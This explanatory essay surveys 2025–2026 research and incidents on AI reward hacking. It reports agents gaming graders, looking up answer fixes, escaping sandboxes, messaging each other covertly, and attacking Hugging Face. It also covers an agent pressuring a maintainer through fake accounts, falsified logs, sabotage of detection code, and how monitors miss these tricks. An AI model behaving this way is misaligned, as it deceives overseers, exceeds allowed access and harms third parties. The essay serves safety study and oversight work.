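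Kezendirane tested whether monitors can tell cheating from honest mistakes. An agent had to match four orders with their delivery records, and its visible score was the share of orders on its list that were marked complete. It could raise the score by removing difficult orders from the list or by marking orders complete without doing the work. To label each run, Kezendirane replayed it, undid the trick and checked whether the score fell. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, produced 60 runs without being prompted to cheat. The table shows how several monitors did on these runs.

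| Monitor | Runs with exploits caught (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to judge actions by their effect on the score | 4 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, told that only the two known tricks count | 13 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, told to judge actions by their effect on the score | 9 | 1 |
| Two fixed rules | 14 | 1 |

Depending on the prompt, the smaller monitor either missed most exploits or flagged most honest failures. The more capable monitor did better on the same evidence, but two simple rules outperformed both. When a developer knows exactly what an exploit looks like, a program may detect it better than a language model.

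Kezendirane also tried padding the list with extra orders, a trick that was not named in the rules or the prompts. If an agent has completed two of its four required orders, its score is 50%. Adding two irrelevant orders and completing them properly raises the score to 67% with no progress on the real task. Gemini flagged none of five scripted examples and none of 25 new ones, although it was prompted to flag any action that raised the score without real progress. It usually described the extra work accurately but didn't treat it as cheating.

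The smaller monitor flagged all 25 new examples and none of 25 similar honest runs, but its explanations described things that hadn't happened. When Kezendirane gave it more evidence, it also flagged 15 of the honest runs. The experiment is small and artificial, but it shows that a monitor can fail to recognise a trick even when it understands each step.

Another approach, used in *hacktrace* (2026), is to detect shortcuts from a model's internal activity as it writes code. When the researchers used this detector to penalise the model during training, the detector kept working, whereas the model learned to evade a detector based on words. They ran this training on only one small model, for at most 360 steps, and did not test deliberate attempts to fool the detector.

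### What human reviewers miss

Developers often train models on human approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which also rewards wrong answers that look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that models do learn to make wrong answers look right. They trained small models to write programs and to answer questions about long passages, using rewards meant to imitate human approval. Paid reviewers then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run.

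After the training, reviewers approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' work, but the work was barely more correct. In one question-answering experiment, the share of wrong answers that reviewers accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. For programs, it rose by 18.3 points. Some models invented evidence or selected it misleadingly. Others wrote programs that were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that reviewers usually look for.

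*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports major bugs in Wen and colleagues' experiments that made the training unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking. Chandna and colleagues fixed and reran one experiment and found no evidence for the original claims. The increases that Wen and colleagues measured are therefore a poor guide to the effects of ordinary training, although Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. But the bugs probably don't explain why reviewers accepted 41% to 47% of the wrong answers to questions about the passages even before the training.

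People were good at spotting cheating in the TRACE benchmark, both mechanical tricks and those that depend on context. But TRACE's engineers had already removed sessions they rejected, more of them from the subjective categories, so the benchmark over-represents cheating that people agree on. People also can't read millions of training attempts, so they usually see only what an automated check selects.

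*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson et al., 2026) combined automated and human review to look for cheating by 22 models on 23 security puzzles, in which an agent has to find a hidden string by breaking into a practice system. A Claude model read every transcript, but early checks showed that it missed signs of cheating in transcripts longer than 100 messages, so the researchers added a program that searched for suspicious commands and web searches. Where the two disagreed, the model looked again, and a person resolved any remaining disagreements. This process is slow and expensive, but it found far more cheating than earlier audits of the same benchmark. Under the basic instructions, 37.1% of successful runs involved cheating, compared with 3.4% in the highest earlier estimate. Part of the difference comes from a broader definition of cheating and from instructions that did not forbid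 it.

### What happens after developers block a route

Many coding tasks come from real software projects. A developer takes a version of the project from before a bug was fixed, asks the model to fix the bug, and scores the result with the tests that came with the real fix. If the project's later history is still in the folder, the model can look up the real fix.

In the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), the Qwen team first tried to block this route with the standard precautions, which remove the later history and the links to the public copy of the project. Later in training, as the model became more capable, it began trying to reconnect to the public copy or download it again. The team knew of no earlier report of this behaviour. Agents needed the network to install software and read documentation, so the team couldn't cut it off. Instead, they blocked any command that combined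 a link to a code repository with a tool for reaching the network, and told the agent what it wasn't allowed to do.

After this second patch, the team inspected runs by hand and concluded that they had "effectively eliminated" the cheating. The model's repair skills improved, and its average turns per task rose from 50 to 130, which suggests that it was doing more of the work itself. Manual inspection can confirm that a known route has closed, but it is weaker evidence that no other has opened. The first patch had failed even though both routes were easy to understand. Similarly, when Lyu and colleagues blocked a pattern, the model soon exploited a different string in some runs.

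Other developers have found the same kind of leak. The models in *Maco-RL* (2026) copied fixes from project history and missing code from built versions of the project and neighbouring folders. The developers removed all of these sources and protected the test files from tampering.

A patch can also keep a model from becoming good at an exploit. *SWE-Master* (2026) blocked a model's attempts to retrieve fixes throughout training, then lifted the block in a test. The model performed slightly worse without the block. The paper suggests that the model tried the newly opened route but had never learned to use it well. If so, blocking a route from the start of training does more good than blocking it after the model has practised using it.

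Gui tested whether models already trained by other companies still have the habit of looking for answers. Each model made three attempts at each of 20 difficult repairs from three large projects (Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM). Gui removed the projects' later history, blocked the network and let the models only read files and plan a repair.

Nearly every model still looked for the answer, usually after starting with honest work and getting stuck. The models first looked for later versions in the project's history, then searched its low-level storage for deleted material, and finally searched the rest of the computer for another copy. The later steps took more specialised knowledge. In one run, a DeepSeek model reasoned that people who build benchmarks often copy a whole project and rewind it, so the fix might still be there. In another, a GLM model repeatedly failed to retrieve a fix it remembered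 from the public project, then worked out the repair by analysis. The models made more attempts to find the answer on harder tasks, and made none on two of the 20 tasks.

Gui's precautions protected the answers but did not stop the models from looking for them. Gui believes the models learned to do this in training environments that leaked answers. This is plausible, but the experiment did not examine the models' training. Engineers also look at newer versions of a project when they are stuck, so the models could have learned the habit from human text.

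Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui ran for comparison, showed almost none of this behaviour. Its only suspicious searches came in a task where Gui considers them ordinary engineering. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. But a problem that seems to be gone in one kind of task can remain in another. Kouremetis and colleagues found that the same model tried to cheat on 65.2% of their security puzzles when it had web access and no instruction against cheating.

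When agents share their work, catching a cheat may not stop others from copying it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% of agents cheated too. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. That last figure is hard to interpret alone, since 33% cheated with no examples to copy when told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted. But the copying of labelled cheats is a good reason for developers to delete cheats from the shared record instead of just labelling them.

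### Could anyone have planned for it?

In March 2026, Anthropic described an exploit that was simple to explain but hard to foresee. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find online, the model worked out which benchmark it was facing and decoded the answers.

Anyone can understand this trick afterwards, which is like a student recognising a past exam and finding the marking guide. The benchmark's makers foresaw part of the problem and encoded the answers to keep them from leaking into web pages and training data, but encoding mainly protects against accidental exposure. There is little sign that anyone planned for a test-taker that would identify the test and then decode the answers. A category like "looking up the answers" would have been too broad to help the makers.

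Developers can search for loopholes before training. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit of 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks. Three leading models tried to pass each task's grader without doing the task, and they couldn't see the grader's code. They succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%. A model judged which successes were real hacks, and people who checked 49 of the affected tasks found no false positives. Other attackers might have found more loopholes, so 22% is best read as a minimum.

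*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) routinely used an agent to search for hacks in its coding tasks. The agent found many routes that the developers had not seen during training and that their clean-up had missed. They closed these routes and ran the agent again on the updated tasks. This is much more practical than asking people to anticipate every trick. But the Qwen model found new routes as it became more capable, so an agent weaker than the model in training could easily miss routes which that model will find.

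Models may keep looking for leaks even after such training. In Gui's test, a smaller version of MiMo-V2.6 was among the models that searched for answers. Its training may have differed from the main model's, so this doesn't show that the clean-up failed.

### When known exploits remain unused

Known loopholes do not always lead to cheating. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI describes a collection it built of about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed grader, and a secure grader checks whether a solution really works. Some exploits are as simple as adding a particular comment, while others are difficult for the best open coding models. The problem descriptions contain hints that a model could use to work out each exploit.

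EleutherAI expected reinforcement learning to produce reward hacking, but the Qwen 3 models it trained learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. This gives some support to the view that people can catch and patch known exploits, because they have more time to patch a loophole if models are slow to learn it. However, EleutherAI didn't test whether patches work. Its models were also much smaller than the leading ones, and its budget limited the runs.

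EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on 13 of the exploit types and tested them on the other 13. The table gives approximate exploit rates on the held-out types.

| Model | Asked to find hacks | Not asked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 35% | under 5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 35% | 25% |

The two models could find new exploits about equally often, but only GPT-OSS 20B often used them without being asked. Blocking the 13 exploits in the fine-tuning examples would not have protected the graders with other flaws. Most of the improvement was in using exploits that the models could already find when asked, but in a few cases a model found an exploit only after fine-tuning.

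### Does it help to tell models not to cheat?

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that telling a model not to cheat barely reduced cheating. This was discouraging because the model seemed able to understand the instruction but did not follow it.

More recent results are mixed. Kouremetis and colleagues ran their security puzzles under three sets of instructions. The basic version did not mention cheating. In the standard version, they told the model to solve the puzzle legitimately and not to search for the answer. In the severe version, they listed forbidden actions, said that someone was monitoring the run, and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure.

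| Instructions | Tasks with attempted cheating | Successful runs with cheating | Honest successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 33.0% | 78 | 132 |
| Standard | 18.6% | 30 | 174 |
| Severe | 8.5% | 11 | 174 |

The standard row leaves out one model that mostly stopped without attempting the tasks. Even so, a few sentences of text raised honest successes by about a third, which suggests that some models had been cheating on puzzles they could solve.

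Individual models responded very differently to the instructions. Gemini 3 Flash attempted to cheat on 30.4% of tasks under the basic instructions, 69.6% under the standard ones and none under the severe ones. The remaining cheating also shifted from web searches towards looking for answers on the computer that ran the test. The severe instructions may have worked partly because they stated that cheating would earn nothing. The result doesn't show that the model would behave as well when it expected nobody to check. A list of forbidden actions also covers only those the developer thought of.

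Instructions helped much less in *BAITBENCH* (2026), where seven leading agents worked on machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts. A monitor judged that 57.1% of runs involved reward hacking, and prompts that stressed valid methods reduced this by only 6.2 percentage points. Agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid. These studies differ too much in tasks, models and wording to show whether newer models follow such instructions better than those METR tested, but they do show that prompts alone are unreliable protection.

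### What low cheating rates leave untested

The best evidence that developers can reduce known kinds of cheating comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its cheating test covers 25 scenarios and 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. The test covers tampering with a score, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one run, an agent assigned to free storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

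OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. All three models learned from large amounts of human text, so something else in how developers build and train models must strongly affect how often they cheat. The tracker can't show whether the lower rates come from better graders, blocked loopholes or training that directly discourages cheating.

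The figures also depend heavily on the tasks. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published cheating rates from its own security tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates including 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, over 475 runs each. The institute treats its rates as minimums because its monitor may have missed some cases. These models are older than GPT-6.2 Astra, so their rates don't contradict Gray Swan's result. But exploit rates rose on Thaman's harder tasks, so a rate from one set of tasks may not hold on another.

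Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. Models are then less likely to have memorised the scenarios, though developers may still train on similar ones. A low score is therefore good evidence that a model usually avoids these kinds of cheating in tasks like these, but much weaker evidence that it would avoid a loophole nobody has thought to include.

A test can also miss a new trick that occurs during the test. If Kezendirane had relied on Gemini to measure cheating, the measured rate for the 25 padded order lists would have been 0%, although all of those runs used the trick.

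## Why can a familiar trick do more harm when machines use it?

A monitor that catches nine cheats in ten may be good enough when there are only ten, but it misses hundreds when there are thousands, even if every one uses a trick that any programmer would recognise.

Several limits keep human fraud down. Cheating takes effort, few people do it at once, cheats fear punishment, and a fraud usually grows slowly enough for somebody to respond. These limits work differently for AI agents, which are models that run commands and carry out tasks by themselves.

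A model can repeat a trick with little effort, because another attempt takes only some computing time. A programmer who fakes a test result to leave work early fakes one result, but a model with the same habit brings it to every task that every customer sets. An operator can also start thousands of copies of that model in an afternoon, all with the same habit.

Defenders also have less time to respond. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes an attack in which AI agents took tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, which would take one analyst about seven working weeks to review at a minute each.

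Human gangs have trouble growing because any new member may inform on the others or get in the way. When Anthropic had groups of agents look for security flaws in software, the agents that could coordinate built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. But coordination became much harder when agents depended on one another's work.

Whether fear of punishment restrains an agent is harder to judge. An agent has no job or liberty to lose, but training can make it avoid failure. In security puzzles run by Kouremetis and colleagues, the instructions that reduced cheating included a warning of automatic failure.

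Operators of AI agents have some advantages over fraud investigators. They can record every command and stop every copy at once. They can also retrain the model to fix every copy that runs the new version, whereas dismissing a dishonest clerk doesn't make the other clerks honest. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports one case in which a developer temporarily halted some training and security tests.

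### A million runs

The basic arithmetic is

undetected cheating runs = runs × cheating rate × share of cheating that the monitor misses

Familiarity mainly lowers the last factor, because people can tell a monitor what to look for. It does nothing to the number of runs.

Suppose agents complete a million runs and cheat in 0.8% of them, the lowest rate in Gray Swan's test. Suppose also that a monitor catches 90% of the cheating and wrongly flags 1% of the honest runs, which would make it much better than any monitor tested on the TRACE benchmark.

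| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating runs | 7,200 | 800 | 8,000 |
| Honest runs | 9,920 | 982,080 | 992,000 |
| All runs | 17,120 | 982,880 | 1,000,000 |

The monitor misses 800 cheating runs. It correctly flags 7,200 others but also flags 9,920 runs that didn't cheat, so 58% of its flags are wrong. At five minutes per flag, one person would need about 36 working weeks to check them all. A small firm with a thousand runs would get about 17 flags, which one person could check in an hour and a half.

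The monitor raises so many false flags because honest runs outnumber cheating ones by 124 to 1. To catch 90% of the cheating and have 90% of its flags be correct, it could wrongly flag only about 0.08% of honest runs.

The monitor still helps a lot, since only 0.08% of the runs it clears involve cheating, a tenth of the original rate. The harm from the 800 runs it misses depends on what the agents did in them. If each wastes an hour of somebody's time, the loss is 20 working weeks. If one exposes a customer database, that run could easily do more harm than the other 799 combined.

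### When copies fail together

Misses by copies of the same model are not independent. If they were, the number missed would almost always be between 720 and 880. *When AI Agents Clash*, a news summary of an Anthropic study, explains that similar models tend to reason in similar ways, so one agent's bad decision can spread quickly through a network.

Suppose agents use ten equally common tricks, and the monitor always recognises nine of them but never the tenth. It still misses 800 runs, but all 800 contain the same trick. If the misses had been accidental, a second, independent check would have cut them to 80, but a second monitor that also fails to recognise the tenth trick would miss all 800.

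The averages are even more misleading if all the copies use the same trick at any one time. Suppose the developer releases a new model every month, each model uses one trick, and the monitor can detect nine in ten of these tricks. With a million runs a month, the monitor usually catches all the cheating, but about one month in ten it misses all 8,000 cheating runs. The long-run average is still 800 missed runs a month, but there is a 72% chance that the monitor will miss all the cheating in at least one month of a given year.

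Shared failures can also help defenders who check cleared runs. In a month with 8,000 misses, a person who read 500 cleared runs at random would have a 98% chance of seeing at least one cheating run. With 800 misses, the chance would be about 33%. If the reader recognises the trick, a single rule may find all the other misses. This is a good reason to read some cleared runs even when the monitor seems to be working well.

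### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack that Axios described began in a test at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. It had turned off the safeguards it uses in its products and had not given the models direct internet access.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

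Many of the agents had tasks they couldn't solve. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from this group. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the agents' goal as obtaining the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to calculate the answers, but expected the scorer to read their records and reject answers they had obtained improperly. OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have scored full marks without attacking anyone.

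Most of the methods would be familiar to a security engineer. The agents used leaked passwords, uploaded malicious files, and used each bit of access to gain more. They also found previously unreported software flaws. OpenAI judges that groups of agents make attackers considerably more capable, though they "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions".

The attack grew quickly because agents shared what they found. After one agent showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server, participation among agents active on the message board rose from about 20% to over 90%. The agents had administrator control in several parts of the company's systems within 13 hours of running their first commands on one of its machines. Some agents risked ruining their own tasks to gather information for the group, a kind of self-sacrifice that is rare among human conspirators. Others recruited agents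 for such experiments from among those with little computing budget left.

OpenAI's account includes several earlier chances to stop them.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves the first message for other agents in the package store |
| About May 26 | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
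| June 26 | Agents gain administrator control of the store |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to the test, but they advise that it need not stop |
| July 4–5 | The store crashes under the agents' activity, and OpenAI discovers the takeover |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again through the rebuilt store |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 19–20 | Another alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the break-in |

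The misuse continued for 54 days, from the first message to the discovery of the takeover. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, writes that OpenAI "remained ignorant" of it until the crash. But according to OpenAI's own account, people at the company had seen parts of the misuse twice by then, while the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Detection doesn't help much if the person who sees the alert lets the test continue.

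The agents obtained passwords, limited internal data and four private code repositories from Hugging Face. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. The agents harmed Hugging Face, though much less than a criminal with the same access could have.

The logs were useful afterwards but difficult to review. Wijk and colleagues reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and used an estimated $400,000 of computing credits in six days. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which is the shared blind spot described in the example above, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them.

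Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, substituting one command or result for another. All the cases they found were small tests, but better fakes would have been harder to notice. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see.

### Fake accounts and a false police tip

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident in the same month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a security challenge AISI ran 122 times with seven models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity. In ten runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

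One Mythos 5 agent was responsible for most of the activity. It submitted malicious code to a public software project and used accounts for several invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the submission in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

Con artists have long used false names and invented supporters. The activity began on July 25, and AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. But AISI thinks several attempts came close to succeeding, because only people's vigilance prevented a worse outcome. The maintainer might have accepted the code if the fake accounts had been more convincing or if the maintainer had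 been more tired.

Anthropic took much longer to report a simpler act. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, describes actions Claude took on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

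Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) covers one of these cases. Anthropic had instructed Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. While doing this on July 18, the model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic notified the police 81 days later, on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

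The tip ended up in spam, so it probably misled nobody. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". This case is weak evidence about reward hacking, because filling in a web form was close to what the task required, but it shows that an act anyone could have recognised as wrong can stay unreported for months when nobody reads the record.

### How often agents cut corners in ordinary work

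These incidents all happened in companies' or institutes' own tests and internal work. The best figures for ordinary use come from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published in August 2026 by the AI research organisation Transluce. It covers 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public collection and some from Transluce's own use of coding agents.

Transluce looked for overselling success, which means making misleading or false claims about the work, such as calling an unfinished task done. It also looked for monitor evasion, which means weakening checks or reviews without permission. Severe cases of each appeared in about 2% of sessions, or roughly 170 sessions per behaviour. Some agents added code to a project's main version without authorisation, or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. Others reasoned that they shouldn't disable a test, then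 quietly disabled it.

At these rates, a million sessions would contain about 20,000 severe cases of each behaviour. But if the judges wrongly marked just 1% of sessions as severe, about half of those cases would be false. Human programmers also call unfinished work done, and these figures don't show that agents do so more often. The argument about scale holds even if agents are no worse than people, as long as they do much more work with less supervision.

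### How one accepted cheat spreads

The calculation for a million runs uses a fixed cheating rate, but in Vaid's experiments the rate depended heavily on what an agent had seen other agents do.

Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, gave agents programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Vaid told the agents not to change the tests or write code to fit particular test inputs, and to stop and explain why if they couldn't complete the task. Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone.

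Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file of their teammates' earlier code. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. In these teams, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In an experiment with three OpenAI models, seeing one example was often enough to lead an agent to cheat.

| Model | No accepted cheats in the file | One | Three |
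|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Agents don't always copy a cheat they see accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one. Starting rates varied between experiments, partly because Vaid told only some agents that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted.

Vaid offers two explanations for the spread. The "accepted" label may act as permission, which fits the finding that copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line in the file stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance. The file also shows agents working code, which could explain why most copied even a cheat labelled "rejected".

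Cheating also spread without labels. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, when honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On the second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. The experiment doesn't show why the two problems differed so much.

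In one experiment, early warnings reduced cheating. When agents saw one unlabelled cheat and no warning, 61 of 80 cheated. With one warning from an honest agent, 12 did, and with two warnings, two did. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% still cheated after a warning. Preventing the system from accepting the cheat in the first place therefore does much more good than correcting it later.

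Spread of this kind would change the earlier arithmetic. Suppose the million runs fall into groups of ten, and in each group one agent works first and the other nine can read its result. Agents cheat in 0.8% of runs, or in 94% if they have seen an accepted cheat. If the grader accepts every cheat by a first agent, the total rises from 8,000 cheating runs to about 14,700. Just over half of these occur in the 800 groups, out of 100,000, where the first agent cheated, so a monitor that misses the trick in one of these groups may miss it nine or ten times.

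The figure would probably be lower than 94% in most work, because honest code could not pass Vaid's tests. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, used only programming tasks, and ran about four-fifths of the agents on a single model.

### Does the limited damage show that the harm is bounded?

These incidents did little lasting damage, which gives some support to the hopeful view. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its systems, and the maintainer rejected the malicious code.

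The incidents also led to new safeguards. OpenAI has extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags worrying activity. It believes the new system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. AISI is adding monitoring that can block actions during a test, and is tightening limits on internet access.

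Some evidence suggests that serious incidents are rare. After an evaluation partner's mistake connected Claude to the open internet during security tests, Anthropic searched its stored transcripts for similar cases. An initial scan selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The review found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. At the 1% false-alarm rate in the earlier example, a review of that size would produce about 92,000 false flags. The reviewer must therefore have been far more selective, which may have made it more likely to miss subtle cases.

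The test settings made misbehaviour more likely. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks and let some of them work for days. In OpenAI's later experiments, attacks on computer systems outside the task could be more than 100 times rarer when its models ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it had no legitimate way to finish.

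The settings don't fully explain the behaviour, because AISI saw similar behaviour in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. But AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, so the agent may sometimes have behaved this way because it believed the scenario was fictional.

The goal of the agents that attacked Hugging Face also limited the damage. They were trying to get a passing score, and they used the passwords and private data they found mainly for that. They had no reason to demand a ransom or destroy data. A criminal could give similar agents a different goal, and OpenAI expects attackers to do so. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, called the attack "a major warning shot" in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence.

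At OpenAI, the fact that the tricks were familiar did little to limit the harm. Being able to stop every copy helps only if someone does it early and the repair holds. Staff recognised suspicious activity on June 27 and traced it to the right test, but let the test continue. The activity may not have seemed urgent because security tests naturally produce activity that looks like an attack. After OpenAI rebuilt the package store and closed the routes it knew about, agents reached the internet again within 47 hours.

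The incidents therefore support the view that people can often contain familiar exploits, but they don't show that familiarity keeps the harm small. The much lower attack rate with OpenAI's normal product settings is more reassuring, since few customers give agents impossible hacking tasks. But if each agent becomes a hundred times less likely to attack and people run a hundred times as many agents, the expected number of attacks stays the same.

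## Can familiar tricks lead on to unfamiliar ones?

Critics of the hopeful view doubt that models' methods will stay as recognisable as those used against Hugging Face. They think practising familiar cheats could lead a model to exploits nobody would recognise.

Familiar tricks could lead to unfamiliar ones in at least four ways. Cheating could change a model's character, teach it to aim at the score itself, lead it to combine known steps in new sequences, or enter the data that trains later models. In each case, an exploit can become more harmful while remaining familiar. For example, a model that moves from deleting a test to forging an eviction notice has become far more dangerous, but lawyers already understand forgery.

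### From cheating on tests to sabotage

The best-known evidence about character comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025). The researchers gave a pre-trained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training where those tricks could work. One trick was the early exit, and another was an object that counts as equal to whatever a test compares it with.

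The training rewarded only passing the tests. But once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved badly on unrelated tasks, an example of emergent misalignment. When the researchers asked about its goals, in about half of its responses its reasoning showed a plan to feign good intentions. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Ordinary training on human approval then made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved as an agent.

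When the model was told during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. Marks and colleagues explain this kind of result by comparing training to raising a child, who learns to be a bully if praised for bullying but learns to act if praised for playing a bully in a school play.

Minor cheating can also lead to serious cheating. Another group of researchers had a language model write 8,993 tasks. Each task explained how the grader worked and clearly forbade the available exploit. In one, a drone surveys a warehouse after a fire and earns a point for every hot spot in its heat images. The drone carries a welding torch, so it could light new fires and then delete the torch from its flight log, the only record the grader searches for misuse.

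The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to exploit tasks where the harm was small, such as a misleading weather forecast that leaves someone out in the rain. Its rate of successful exploitation on tasks that required serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. When they fine-tuned it only on tasks without oversight, its rate on tasks that required evading oversight rose from 23% to 50%. All the tasks were artificial and similar in structure, so the model may partly have learned how to win this kind of puzzle. The prompts also spelled out the grader's blind spots, which real tasks rarely do.

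In both experiments the models ended up doing things that people already do. Employees sabotage projects and lie about their intentions, and some firefighters have lit fires. The results therefore support the claim that exploits stay recognisable, but count heavily against the idea that recognisable exploits are harmless. They also make exploits look harder to anticipate, because a developer who finds a model quitting tests early has no obvious reason to check whether it is also sabotaging a different project.

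### How a trait spreads without a reward

Misbehaviour can spread in this way because training changes the probability of whole outputs. Whatever else a high-scoring output contains becomes more common along with the part that earned the score. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe the effect with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s measure how strongly an output shows some trait, and let ω be the factor by which one training step multiplies that output's probability. Then

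change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s)

The covariance on the right is positive when outputs that show the trait tend to gain probability, and negative when they tend to lose it. The formula holds for any trait that depends only on the prompt and the output. For traits inside the network, the formula needs a second term, because the network may come to represent them differently.

Suppose 20% of a model's outputs cheat. Half of these also contain a lie in their closing summary, compared with 5% of the rest, so lies appear in 14% of all outputs. If a training step doubles the share of cheating outputs to 40% and leaves the rate of lying within each group unchanged, lies appear in 23% of outputs, even if the grader never reads the summaries. The covariance is 0.09, which matches the rise of nine percentage points.

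Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small Qwen model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a suggested answer from a user, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the trained model followed nearly every wrong suggestion in a separate test. Each question had four options, so a suggestion that was right half the time was better than a guess, and a model that was poor at arithmetic earned more reward by deferring to the user. The equation's estimates closely matched the measured change.

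The sampling limit on exploits applies here too. If no output shows a trait, training can't spread it.

### Learning to follow the grader

Reward-seeking is one trait that could spread like this. It means trying to score well with the grader for its own sake, even against what users or developers want. It is hard to measure because a model that follows its grader and a model that follows its developers act identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

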